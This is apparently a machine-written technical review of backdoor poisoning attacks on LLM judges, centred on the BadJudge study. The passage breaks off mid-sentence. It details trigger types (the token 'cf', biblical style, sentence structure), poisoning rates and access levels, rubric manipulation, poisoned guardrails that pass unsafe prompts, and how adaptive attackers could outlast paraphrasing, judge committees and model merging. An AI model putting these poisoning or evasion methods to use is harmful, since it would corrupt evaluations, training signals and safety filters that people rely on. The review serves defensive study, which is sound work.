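# Input paraphrasing, judge diversity and model merging as defenses for poisoned LLM judges

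## Judges, triggers and how a defense is measured

A language model judge is a large language model that scores or compares text from other models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. An attacker can plant a hidden behavior, called a backdoor, in a judge by slipping doctored examples into its training data or by publishing doctored weights for others to download. The judge can then give top marks to any answer that contains a hidden signal, called the trigger, while grading everything else normally.

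Three defenses require fairly few resources: rewriting the answer before it reaches the judge, asking several judges instead of one, and averaging the judge's weights with those of another model. There is little direct evidence on how well they work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security literature on judges and discusses eight studies of attacks against them, but only one, BadJudge, plants a backdoor. Much of what researchers know about the defenses therefore comes from other kinds of backdoored models, or from clean judges under other kinds of attack, and only partly applies to poisoned judges.

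### What a judge does

Al Masoud and colleagues define a judge as a function R = P(X, C). The model P evaluates a candidate text X using a context C, which holds the instructions and grading criteria, and returns a result R. The model that wrote X is the candidate model. In pointwise judging, X holds one answer and R is a score. In pairwise judging, X holds two answers and R names the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. If X holds more than two answers, R is a ranking.

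Some judges are general models, such as GPT-4, given a grading prompt. Others, such as JudgeLM, Auto-J and the Prometheus family, have been trained further (fine-tuned) on examples of grading. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists all of these as expert models for judging. A Prometheus-style pointwise judge receives the user's instruction, the candidate text, a reference answer worth full marks and a rubric that describes each score. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

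LLM judges rank models on leaderboards. MT-Bench reports pointwise scores, while AlpacaEval reports how often a model beats a baseline in pairwise comparison. Judges also serve as guardrails, labeling a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, their preferences replace human ones as the training signal. Poisoning a judge used this way affects more than its scores, because the model in training will learn to produce whatever the judge rewards.

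The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging affects security, but neither format is safer in every case. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that four open judges had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases, against 9% when the same judges scored each answer alone. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, also measured an advantage of 8.6 percentage points for whichever system came first in a pairwise prompt. However, pointwise scores are easier to inflate with a short adversarial phrase, according to work by Raina and colleagues that Al Masoud and colleagues review, because in a pairwise comparison the phrase has to win from both positions. All of these results come from clean judges, so they show how much verdicts can shift without poisoning.

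The two formats can also disagree about the same pair. A judge can pick a clear winner between two answers whose separate scores barely differ, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the pairwise–pointwise gap. A defense's results on scores may therefore not hold for preferences, or vice versa.

### How a backdoor gets in, and how it differs from a prompt injection

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, divide a backdoor attack into three stages.

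1. Poison. The attacker takes a small part of the training set, inserts the trigger into each example and, where possible, changes the label to the verdict they want. For a pointwise judge that means a mediocre answer with the trigger in it and a score of 5 beside it.
2. Train. The victim fine-tunes the judge on the mixture. Training lowers the error on the clean examples and on the poisoned ones together, so the judge learns ordinary grading and, alongside it, the rule that the trigger means top marks.
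3. Activate. The owner deploys the judge, which behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

Unlike an attack on an ordinary classifier, an attack on a judge requires someone to get the trigger into the candidate text. In BadJudge, the attacker also controls a candidate model and trains it to put the trigger in every answer. The poisoned judge then rewards those answers.

Prompt injection needs no access to training. The attacker writes text that a clean judge will mistake for instructions, such as a command to declare this answer the winner. Variants dress the command up. In complex word bombardment, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a run of rare and difficult words precedes it; in contextual misdirection, relevant-looking material and a breaking pattern lead up to it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the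 Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, draw the line by what the attacker controls. An adversarial attacker controls the input when the model runs and has no hand in its training, while a backdoor attacker controls part of the training and, in the standard case, nothing afterwards. (The BadJudge attacker has both.)

The choice of defense depends on whether the attack is an injection or a backdoor. An injection exploits a weakness that many models share, and Al Masoud and colleagues report that injections built for one open judge succeeded on others 50 to 63% of the time. A backdoor is specific to the judge that learned it. A second judge trained on clean data should not react to the letters "cf", so outvoting a poisoned judge ought to be easier than outvoting a clean one that is vulnerable to injection. Merging models to average away a backdoor also makes sense in principle,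 but a clean judge's vulnerability to injection was not planted in its weights, so merging has nothing planted to remove.

Clean judges can have weaknesses that look like triggers, though nobody planted them. Zhao and colleagues, also in that survey, found that clean judges serving as reward models accept wrong answers in up to 80% of cases when the response is only an opener such as "Thought process:".

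### Three kinds of trigger

BadJudge uses three triggers. Its appendix shows each one applied to the same answer, which advises a school principal whose teachers are quarreling in public.

- A rare token: the answer begins with "cf" and is otherwise unchanged.
- A biblical style: the advice now urges the teachers "to put on the whole armour of God for the battle".
- A fixed sentence structure, with a subordinate clause in front: "if they do this, students can benefit from a mixture".

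Rare tokens are the oldest of these triggers. *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020) traces "cf" and "bb" to earlier work by Kurita and colleagues and argues that a human reader or a grammar checker would spot them at once. Style and structure triggers are harder to notice but damage the text more. In the structural version of the school example, "traditional and concept-driven" approaches become "traditional and traditional" ones, which a careful grader should mark down.

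Style and structure triggers are also made with paraphrasing software. Tong and colleagues made the biblical-style trigger with a style-transfer model called STRAP and the structural trigger with SCPN, a paraphraser that rewrites sentences to fit a chosen grammatical template. A defender who paraphrases the candidate text is therefore rewriting it a second time, and the result depends on whether the second rewrite happens to remove what the first one added. The "cf" trigger is easier to remove, because almost any rewrite will drop a meaningless token.

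### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-bearing answers that receive the verdict the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[J(\tilde{y}_i) = k\right]$$

Here J is the judge, ỹ is an answer with the trigger in it, k is the attacker's target (a score of 5, say) and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free answers y on which the judge matches a reference verdict R:

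$$\mathrm{CACC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[J(y_i) = R(y_i)\right]$$

The reference can be a human label, but BadJudge uses the score from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. Only an exact match counts, so scoring a 5 as a 4 is as wrong as scoring it as a 1. The unpoisoned pointwise judge agrees with the reference 42.5% of the time, while random guessing among the five scores would give about 20%. The test set has only 80 answers, so one changed verdict moves any rate measured on them by 1.25 points. At 42.5%, the sampling standard error is about 5.5 points, so small differences in clean accuracy, in either direction, deserve little weight.

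A judge with no backdoor can still have a high attack success rate (ASR). If it gives each of the five scores equally often, matching the labels in BadJudge's training set, one answer in five gets a 5 and the ASR is 20%. In practice this base rate depends on the answers and on the target score. Before poisoning, the judges of Tong and colleagues gave the top score to between 0 and 14% of the attacker's answers, most of which were weak. In a second experiment the attacker wanted a competitor's model to get the lowest score, and the clean judges already gave it that score in 61 to 81% of cases. An ASR of 95% therefore reflects a much smaller effect of poisoning in the second experiment than in the first.

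Shen and colleagues showed how far the base rate can mislead. They trained text classifiers on clean data and on poisoned data, then tested both on the same trigger-bearing sentences. These are the results for BERT, an early language model, on the sentiment of film reviews:

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
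| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Biblical style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 points |

A model that had never seen a poisoned example gave the attacker's label to four fifths of the biblical sentences. The rewriting had pushed some sentences far from the training data and had changed the meaning of others so that the attacker's label was correct. Shen and colleagues propose reporting ASRD, the absolute difference between the poisoned and clean models' attack success rates. A signed difference is better for judges because poisoning sometimes lowers the rate, and an absolute value would count that failure as a strong attack.

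Judges may suffer from the same confusion, since a change of tone alone flipped many pairwise verdicts in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues. Another guard is to count only the cases where the attacker has something to gain. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) computes attack success rate only on inputs whose true label differs from the target, and the trigger test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) skips any pair that the reward model (a model that scores answers during training) already ranks wrongly without the trigger.

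ASR can also miss an attack that works. It counts only top scores, so a judge that gave every triggered answer a 4 would have an ASR of zero. Those scores would still be high enough to matter on a leaderboard. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers and found a median gain of 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 5. In one BadJudge setting, the mean score rose by a full point while the ASR rose from 0 to 1.25%. An evaluation should therefore report the mean score with the ASR. It should also report clean accuracy, because a broken judge that gives every answer a 1 would have an ASR of zero too.

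### Three defenses and the access they need

None of the three defenses requires the defender to know the trigger, or even that one exists. They differ in how much access to the judge the defender needs.

Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite text before the judge reads it. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on attacks against the memory of AI agents, describes the goal as breaking up adversarial surface forms while preserving intent. Normalization strips formatting or deletes odd tokens without using a model. Both methods work with a judge behind an API, since the defender only has to change the judge's input. Paraphrasing requires one extra model call per answer and a rewriter that the attacker has not also poisoned. Tong and colleagues object on principle that people use model judges partly because they respond to style, so a rewrite may change the qualities the judge is meant to grade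 and disadvantage honest candidates. That worry is reasonable, and defenders can test it by measuring clean accuracy.

A committee sends the same candidate text to several judges and combines their verdicts. This also needs only ordinary API access, with one call per member. If a poisoned judge gives an answer 5 and two clean judges give it 2, the poisoned vote raises the mean to 3 but leaves the median at 2. The protection depends on the members not sharing a backdoor. Different prompts to one judge all use the same weights, and judges that learned from the same public data may have learned the same poison. Anand found that, even among clean judges, those from different model families disagree 2.17 times as much as those within a family.

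Model merging changes the judge itself. The defender takes two models that started from the same base model and averages them weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

BadJudge sets α to 0.5, so the merged model keeps half of each model's changes from fine-tuning, including half of whatever the poison changed in model A. With N models in equal shares, each contributes 1/N, or about 14% for seven, as in the merging tests in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026). Defenders hope the backdoor fades faster than the grading skill, which the other models share. Merging adds no computation when the judge runs, but it requires the most access of the defenses. The defender needs the judge's weights, so only the company that runs a closed judge can merge it. The defender also needs a second model from the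 same base, because the weights of unrelated models do not correspond position by position.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defense's test results mean little unless they include adaptive attacks by an attacker with ample computing power. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defenses held attack success to as little as 1% on a standard set of injections, but the rate rose above 95% when the attack searched for weaknesses in each defense. None of the 12 was a defense against backdoors, though the paper notes that backdoor defenses have a similar history.

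With a backdoor, the attacker has to commit to a trigger and a set of poisoned examples before the defender chooses anything, and usually cannot revise them once the judge is in service. An adaptive attacker therefore has to anticipate the defense, by choosing a trigger style that tends to survive paraphrasing, poisoning data that several committee members are likely to share, or training the backdoor so that it still fires after the model is averaged with others.

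## BadJudge: training a judge to reward a planted trigger

In BadJudge, Tong and colleagues poisoned both a judge and the candidate model whose answers it would grade, then measured how much a hidden trigger raised the candidate's score.

### The two poisoned models

To build the judge, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, for one pass over 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, the grading data behind the first Prometheus judge. They set aside about 10% of the data for poisoning. Each example holds an answer, a paragraph of feedback and a score. The attack alters the answer and, where the attacker can, the score, but not the feedback. In the school-principal example, the feedback still contains the criticism that the answer "lacks the depth of a score 5 response", but the next sentence gives it a 5. Examples like this train the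 judge to write an ordinary critique and then give a score that contradicts it.

The candidate model was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat data with the trigger at the start of every answer. The attacker owns this model and loses nothing if it always emits the trigger. Fine-tuning is unnecessary for a token such as "cf", since anyone who serves a model can add two letters to its output in code. It is useful for a style or structure trigger, which requires rewriting the answer.

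The test used the 80 prompts of MT-Bench. The candidate's answers were poor, with a mean score of 1.6 to 1.7 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini. An unpoisoned judge should have scored them low, which left the backdoor plenty of room to raise the scores.

### Three levels of access

BadJudge grades attackers by how much of the judge's training data they control.

With **minimal access**, the attacker controls only the text of some answers. The realistic case is web poisoning, where someone posts pages in the hope that a developer will collect them for training, or buys an expired domain whose address still appears in a published dataset. The attacker cannot set the label but can post an excellent answer containing the trigger and expect it to get a high score. To simulate this, Tong and colleagues drew a random subset of the data and put the trigger only into answers that already had a score of 5.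 If labels were spread evenly over the five scores, a 10% subset of 10,000 examples would yield about 2,000 triggered ones.

With **partial access**, the attacker also controls the label. An example is a dishonest annotator on a crowdsourced project who writes prompts for two models and rates their replies. For this setting, BadJudge inserted the trigger into a random subset and changed every label in it to 5.

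With **full access**, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison. This setting represents a victim who downloads a poisoned judge from a public model repository, or a company with a saboteur on its staff. Tong and colleagues poisoned only answers that had scored below 5 and relabeled them all as 5, so that only the trigger could explain the new score. They call this setting weight poisoning, but they changed the data and then trained normally. An attacker who publishes weights could also change the training procedure, and so might do more damage than these results show.

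### How far the scores moved

These are the results when the attacker wanted a 5 for its own model. Clean accuracy before poisoning was 42.5% in every row.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score, before → after | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare token | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 55.0% |
| Minimal | Biblical style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Minimal | Sentence structure | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
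| Partial | Rare token | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Partial | Biblical style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Partial | Sentence structure | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Full | Rare token | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Full | Biblical style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full | Sentence structure | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

When the attacker had full access and used a rare token as the trigger, the number of answers the judge scored 5 rose from 0 to 75 out of 80, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same model's answers an average of 1.61. That increase is too large to be sampling noise.

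The minimal-access attack mostly failed. The 20% score inflation that Tong and colleagues report for web poisoning in their abstract is the rare token's gain of one point on a five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the mean score. This is not surprising, because when an answer deserves a 5, the judge can learn to predict that label from the answer itself, so training teaches it little about the trigger.

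A more careful clean-label attacker might do better. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* studies an attacker who also leaves labels alone but chooses which examples to modify. On IMDB film reviews, a style trigger in 1 to 2% of the training data brought the ASR close to 100%. On a hate-speech dataset, the same method reached only about 60% with 10% of the data poisoned. The models were classifiers with few possible labels, and BadJudge's minimal attacker can't choose which examples to poison, so the result is only a reason not to assume that web poisoning of judges is harmless.

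Tong and colleagues conclude that severity rises with access. That holds for the rare token and the sentence structure, but the biblical style did better with partial access (85.0%) than with full access (62.5%). The jump from partial to full access is also hard to explain for the rare token. With partial access, about four fifths of the poisoned examples (roughly 8,000) had their labels changed, and the ASR reached 25%. In a separate experiment with full access, the ASR was over 75% with only about 1,000 poisoned examples. The only designed difference is that some of the partial attacker's examples deserved their score of 5 anyway, which seems too small to explain the gap.

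Chance variation between runs may account for part of it. The unpoisoned judge should give the biblical answers about the same mean score whichever attack follows, yet its "before" means are 1.55, 2.38 and 1.77. Tong and colleagues write that they averaged the main results over three random seeds (separate runs with different random choices), but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/80, which would be unlikely if each were an average of three runs. The large effects would hold up in a repeat, but the ranking of triggers and the differences between neighboring rows might not.

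Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because an owner who notices bad grading will stop using the judge. It fell to 23.8% for the partial-access style judge and 25.0% for the full-access structure judge, not far above random guessing. An owner who checked those judges against any trusted labels would have noticed a problem. On their conference poster, Tong and colleagues describe clean accuracy as similar across all settings, which is fair for the rare token but not for these two judges.

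In the experiment on a competitor's answers, the judge's clean accuracy fell in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average. With partial or full access, the share of lowest scores rose to between 95 and 100%, but the mean score, already near 1, fell by only 0.25 to 0.51 points.

### How little poison is enough

The best-known claim from BadJudge is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. The paper gives several different figures for this result, all for a rare-token trigger with full access. In the results text, the ASR is 81.2% and the mean score rises from 1.4 to 4.6. In the appendix table, the ASR is 76.3% and the mean score rises from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double. The introduction gives an ASR of 76.4%.

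The disagreement over clean accuracy is more serious. Tong and colleagues describe a marginal drop of around 5 points, but in the appendix table clean accuracy at 1% poisoning falls from 45.0% to 22.5%. If the table is right, the cheapest version of the attack wrecked the judge's ordinary grading. The table has an error of its own, however. At 10% poisoning it lists an ASR of 95.0% and a mean score of 4.43. If 95% of the scores are 5 and the rest are as low as possible, the mean is

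$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 4.8,$$

so 4.43 is impossible. The attack clearly works at 1%, but how well it stays hidden at that rate is uncertain.

One reason for caution about the percentages is the training objective in the paper, which adds two averages:

$$\tilde{\Theta} = \arg\min_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\Theta),y\big) + \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}'|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\in \tilde{D}'} L\big(f(\tilde{x};\Theta),\tilde{y}\big)$$

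Here f is the model with parameters Θ, L is the training error, D is the clean data, N is its size and D̃′ is the poisoned set. Read literally, the formula gives 1,000 poisoned examples as much total weight as 99,000 clean ones, so the poisoning rate would hardly matter. The attack algorithm in the appendix mixes the two sets, so the formula is probably loose notation, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

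Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this for models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The same pattern appears in pretraining. In the runs described in The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor but 250 were enough, for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

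*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that call software tools, separately varied the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) and clean examples (795 to 3,181) across 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, while their share of the training data had no consistent relation to it. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. But without enough clean examples, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

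BadJudge does not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, because it varied the share while apparently keeping the dataset size fixed. The smallest share it tested, 1%, was about 1,000 examples. If judges behave like the models in the later experiments, a developer cannot rely on adding clean data to protect against the attack, and fewer than 1,000 poisoned examples might be enough to plant the backdoor. However, none of those experiments used a judge, and their backdoors taught simpler behavior than grading.

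Tong and colleagues also estimate what it would take to attack Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. They put 1% of its data at 2,400 questions and 900 votes. The estimate applies to a judge trained on this data. A backdoor in that judge would not affect the leaderboard's own ranking.

### Other judges and other places for the trigger

Two more judges, trained on the same data with the rare token and full access, were also vulnerable. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat went from an ASR of 0 to 90.0%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1.25% to 78.75%. Tong and colleagues call Llama the most robust of the three, but its mean score still rose from 1.45 to 4.69. The 17 answers that did not receive a 5 averaged about 3.5, more than double the original mean. Qwen's result is less informative because it was barely working as a judge before poisoning, with a clean accuracy of 27.5%.

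The trigger can be in the user's instruction or the scoring rubric instead of the candidate text. All three are part of the judge's prompt, and different people may have written them. With "cf" in the instruction, the ASR reached 60.0% and the mean score 3.81. With "cf" in the rubric, they reached 67.5% and 4.44. A defense that only rewrites the candidate text would leave the trigger in place in both cases.

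These attacks serve a different purpose. A pointwise judge that reacts to a trigger in the instruction will inflate the score of every answer to that question, including those from the attacker's rivals. That could corrupt a training signal or make a benchmark useless, but it would not lift one model up a leaderboard. With reward models, however, a trigger in the prompt can change which of two answers scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests for such a backdoor by placing a token in the prompt that both answers share, just before the reply begins. If the model is backdoored, it scores the worse answer above the better one, although neither has changed.

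Poisoning of reward models predates BadJudge. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in training from human feedback, cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which poisoning 1 to 5% of the preference data was enough to steer a model. BadJudge extended the attack to judges that write feedback and grades, and paired the poisoned judge with a candidate model built to exploit it.

An attacker may be able to bias a judge through its rubric without poisoning its training. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Ding and colleagues that searches for small changes in a rubric's wording. The altered rubric performs normally on benchmark checks but shifts the judge's preferences elsewhere, cutting its accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness tasks and 27.9% on harmlessness tasks. The bias carried over to other judges, and independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals. The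 attack puts the rubric at risk in the same way a backdoor does, but it isn't a backdoor because no trigger sets it off and the judge's weights stay clean.

### Pairwise judges

For pairwise judging, Tong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Preference-Collection, a dataset of answer pairs, and compared the attacker's answers with those of another open model, Gemma-9b-it. Of the nine combinations of access and trigger, only full access with the rare token gave a strong attack. The judge then preferred the attacker's answer 95.0% of the time, up from 22.5%. In a separate test at 1% poisoning, the figure was 98.8%.

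The rare token raised the attacker's win rate by 12.5 points with minimal access and lowered it by 2.5 points with partial access. Style and structure triggers lowered it at every access level. With full access, the biblical style cut the win rate from 21.2% to 10.0%, and the structure trigger cut it to 6.25%.

Rewriting damages the answers, which may account for part of this. In one training example, the biblical version of an answer moderating a climate discussion includes "Praise ye the LORD", and parts of the structural version read like a failed translation. Damage alone does not explain the drop, however, because the unpoisoned judge preferred the attacker's answers about a fifth of the time. Poisoning also lowered the judges' clean accuracy from 76–79% to 42–65%, with six of the nine settings below chance (50%). These judges may have learned the task so poorly that the failed triggers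 are weak evidence of how a competent pairwise judge would respond to a style backdoor.

### Guardrails and rerankers

The attack also worked on two models related to the judge. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, a small guardrail model. The share of triggered unsafe prompts that it passed as safe rose 38 points, from 45.0% without poisoning to 82.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. (They give 89% in the abstract and 83.9% in the discussion, but 82.9% in both the results table and the poster.)

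The other target was a BERT reranker, which sorts documents by relevance before a language model reads them. The attack put "cf" into 20,000 of 200,000 training passages. The poisoned document then came first for 96.9% of 6,980 test queries, compared with 0.7% with a clean model. This is the largest test in the paper, but BERT ranks text without writing feedback, so it is the least like an LLM judge.

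Newer work has confirmed the risk to guardrails. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of a safety classifier's training data, all of it in one class, made the classifier miss 87% of harmful queries. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the same small number of poisoned examples could backdoor a safety classifier regardless of the size of its training set. The backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust when the training set contained no prompt injections, so a defender might notice the side effects without finding the trigger. Both results come from classifiers, which are easier to corrupt than models that write evaluations.

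### How far the results reach

The judges in BadJudge have seven or eight billion parameters and come from 2023 and 2024. Stronger judges might grade clean answers better, which would make a backdoor stand out, or they might learn the backdoor more efficiently. The experiment does not show which would happen. It also used only one candidate model, whose answers were consistently weak. A leaderboard attacker would more likely have a decent model and want it to look excellent, and an attack that raises a score from 3 to 4 would be much harder to notice than one that raises it from 1.5 to 4.9.

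The measure of clean accuracy is also weak. It uses GPT-4o-mini's grades as the reference, and GPT-4o-mini has its own biases, so a poisoned judge can gain accuracy by drifting toward them. This may be why the minimal-access rare-token judge improved from 42.5% to 55.0% after poisoning, though with 80 answers the gain could also be chance. Human grades for the same answers would have been a better reference.

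The review by Al Masoud and colleagues lists no replication of the attack on a judge. The evidence for the rare-token trigger with full access is still good, since the trigger worked on three architectures, in both judging formats and at every poisoning rate that Tong and colleagues tried. The evidence for style and structure triggers is one set of runs on one pointwise judge and failures on its pairwise counterpart.

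## The defenses tested on the BadJudge evaluators

Tong and colleagues tested six defenses on their poisoned judges. Three look for signs of an attack: ONION searches the answer for words that do not fit, BKI searches for words that disturb the judge's internal state, and a consistency check compares the judge's feedback with its score. The other three change the judge's behavior by adding worked examples to its prompt, training it further on clean data, or averaging its weights with a second judge's.

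Tong and colleagues favor averaging. They report in their abstract that it brings the attack success rate near zero, which is correct for the pointwise judge, but the results in their appendix for the pairwise judge are much weaker.

### ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed catching triggers by their effect on fluency. A stray token such as "cf" makes a sentence less predictable, so deleting it should make the sentence more predictable again. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns each word a high probability given the words before it. For a text of n words,

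$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The method has four steps.

1. GPT-2, a small and early language model, computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. The defender removes word i and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains.
3. The word's suspicion score is the drop in perplexity, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. If fᵢ is above a threshold, the defender deletes the word.

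ONION's language model has to suit the text it checks. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code, before applying ONION to programs. Using ONION to defend a judge that grades both code and prose would require matching the language model to each kind of text.

ONION's threshold matters even more. *MSDT* (2022) gives its range as −100 to 0. At 0, ONION deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity, and at −100 it also deletes many words whose removal raises it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0 for unfamiliar datasets. BadJudge does not report the threshold it used.

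Tong and colleagues changed the last step to flag the whole answer as triggered instead of deleting words from it. They tested this version on the full-access judges, and the table below compares its results with those of the other two detectors. Each cell gives the share of answers containing a trigger that were flagged, then the share of clean answers that were flagged.

| Trigger | ONION | BKI | Feedback against score |
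|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 93.75% / 82.5% | 0% / 20.0% | 26.25% / 77.5% |
| Biblical style | 81.25% / 81.25% | 0% / 20.0% | 66.25% / 77.5% |
| Sentence structure | 78.75% / 81.25% | 52.5% / 20.0% | 42.5% / 77.5% |

ONION flagged 93.75% of the answers containing the rare token "cf", but it also flagged 82.5% of the clean answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers carry the token, ONION flags about 9 of them and about 817 of the 990 clean answers. Only 1.1% of the flagged answers then carry the trigger, compared with 1% of the whole batch, so a flag is almost no evidence that an answer is poisoned. For the biblical-style trigger, ONION flagged triggered and clean answers equally often, and for the sentence-structure trigger, it flagged triggered answers slightly less often than clean ones. Both results make sense, because neither trigger is a single word that the defender could remove.

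The length of the answers probably explains many of the false alarms. The detector flags an answer if any one of its words crosses the threshold. If each ordinary word has a small chance q of crossing it by accident, and the words are independent, the chance of flagging a clean answer of n words is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With q = 0.87%, this is about 82.5% for a 200-word answer but only 16% for a 20-word sentence. A method that works tolerably on one-sentence film reviews could therefore fail on chatbot answers, even if it treats individual words the same way.

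The same reasoning suggests that the 93.75% detection rate overstates how well ONION finds "cf". A triggered answer counts as detected even when the word that crossed the threshold is not "cf". If other words cross the threshold in 82.5% of triggered answers, as they do in clean ones, "cf" needs to cross it in only about 64% of triggered answers to produce the reported rate.

On their poster, Tong and colleagues rule out ONION and BKI because false positives do too much harm to fairness. That is a good reason not to disqualify flagged answers, but Qi and colleagues designed ONION to delete suspicious words, and losing a few words from a long answer would hurt an honest candidate much less than disqualification. BadJudge does not report how often the judge still gave a 5 after ONION had deleted those words, or how much the judge's clean accuracy fell.

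Recent results for ONION on other backdoored language models, in classification tasks, are mixed. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) measured attack success after ONION had cleaned the input. On AG's News, a news-topic dataset, the CBA attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, while the Sleeper attack stayed at 100%. On TREC, a dataset of questions, CBA ranged from 1.6% to 50.2%, and three other attacks stayed at 97.8% or above. The same paper uses clean data to set the threshold for its detection tests. A judge's owner could do the same by choosing a threshold that flags, say, 5% of clean answers, then checking how many "cf" answers it still catches. Tong and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so the 82.5% false-positive rate may be due to a poorly chosen threshold as well as a poor method.

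### Keyword detection

Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI) comes from Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state h after each word. Chen and Dai score a word partly by how much it changes that state:

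$$f_1(w_i)=\lVert h_i-h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty$$

The first score is the largest change in any single component of the state. The second is how far the state at the end of the text moves when the defender modifies the text. The highest-scoring words in each training example go into a dictionary, along with their labels, how often they occur and their average scores. A trigger should stand out because it occurs often, always with the same label, and has a high average score. The defender deletes every training example that contains the suspicious word and trains a new model on the rest. On four datasets, this removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples without any trusted data.

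In BadJudge, Tong and colleagues applied the idea to the judge's test inputs instead of its training data. They added up each token's effect on the judge's hidden states over the whole test set and flagged answers containing the tokens with the highest totals. This version flagged none of the rare-token answers and 20% of the clean ones.

Using totals may be part of the problem. A common word that appears ten times in every answer can have a larger total than a "cf" that appears once, even if "cf" has a much bigger effect each time. Chen and Dai's use of averages and labels guards against this. Totals could also explain the one partial success, on the structure trigger. Many sentences in the sample of structural answers that Tong and colleagues print begin with "if" or "when", so those words would have high totals.

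The test therefore does not show whether BKI could clean a judge's training data, which would be its natural use against a dishonest annotator, since the developer has the data and can retrain. BKI might not work for this, because Chen and Dai assume that the trigger is made of fixed words, so the method would miss a biblical style. They also assume a classifier with a few labels, whereas these judges write a paragraph before each score.

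### Checking the feedback against the score

The third detector looks for a critical paragraph followed by a score of 5, the mismatch that BadJudge's poisoning trains evaluators to produce. Tong and colleagues gave a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, five examples and told it to answer "yes" if the feedback contradicted the score and "no" otherwise.

The model flagged 26.25% of the rare-token answers and 77.5% of the clean ones, so it separated the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction. Tong and colleagues conclude that it could not tell them apart, but a checker without that ability would flag both at about the same rate.

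The examples in the prompt may explain this, because all five use "yes" and "no" in the opposite sense from the instruction above them. In the first, the feedback is full of praise, the score is 5 and the answer is "yes". In the third, the feedback complains that a response is brief and uninteresting, the score is 5 and the answer is "no". If the model followed the examples, its "no" meant a contradiction.

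Reading the results that way gives the following rates:

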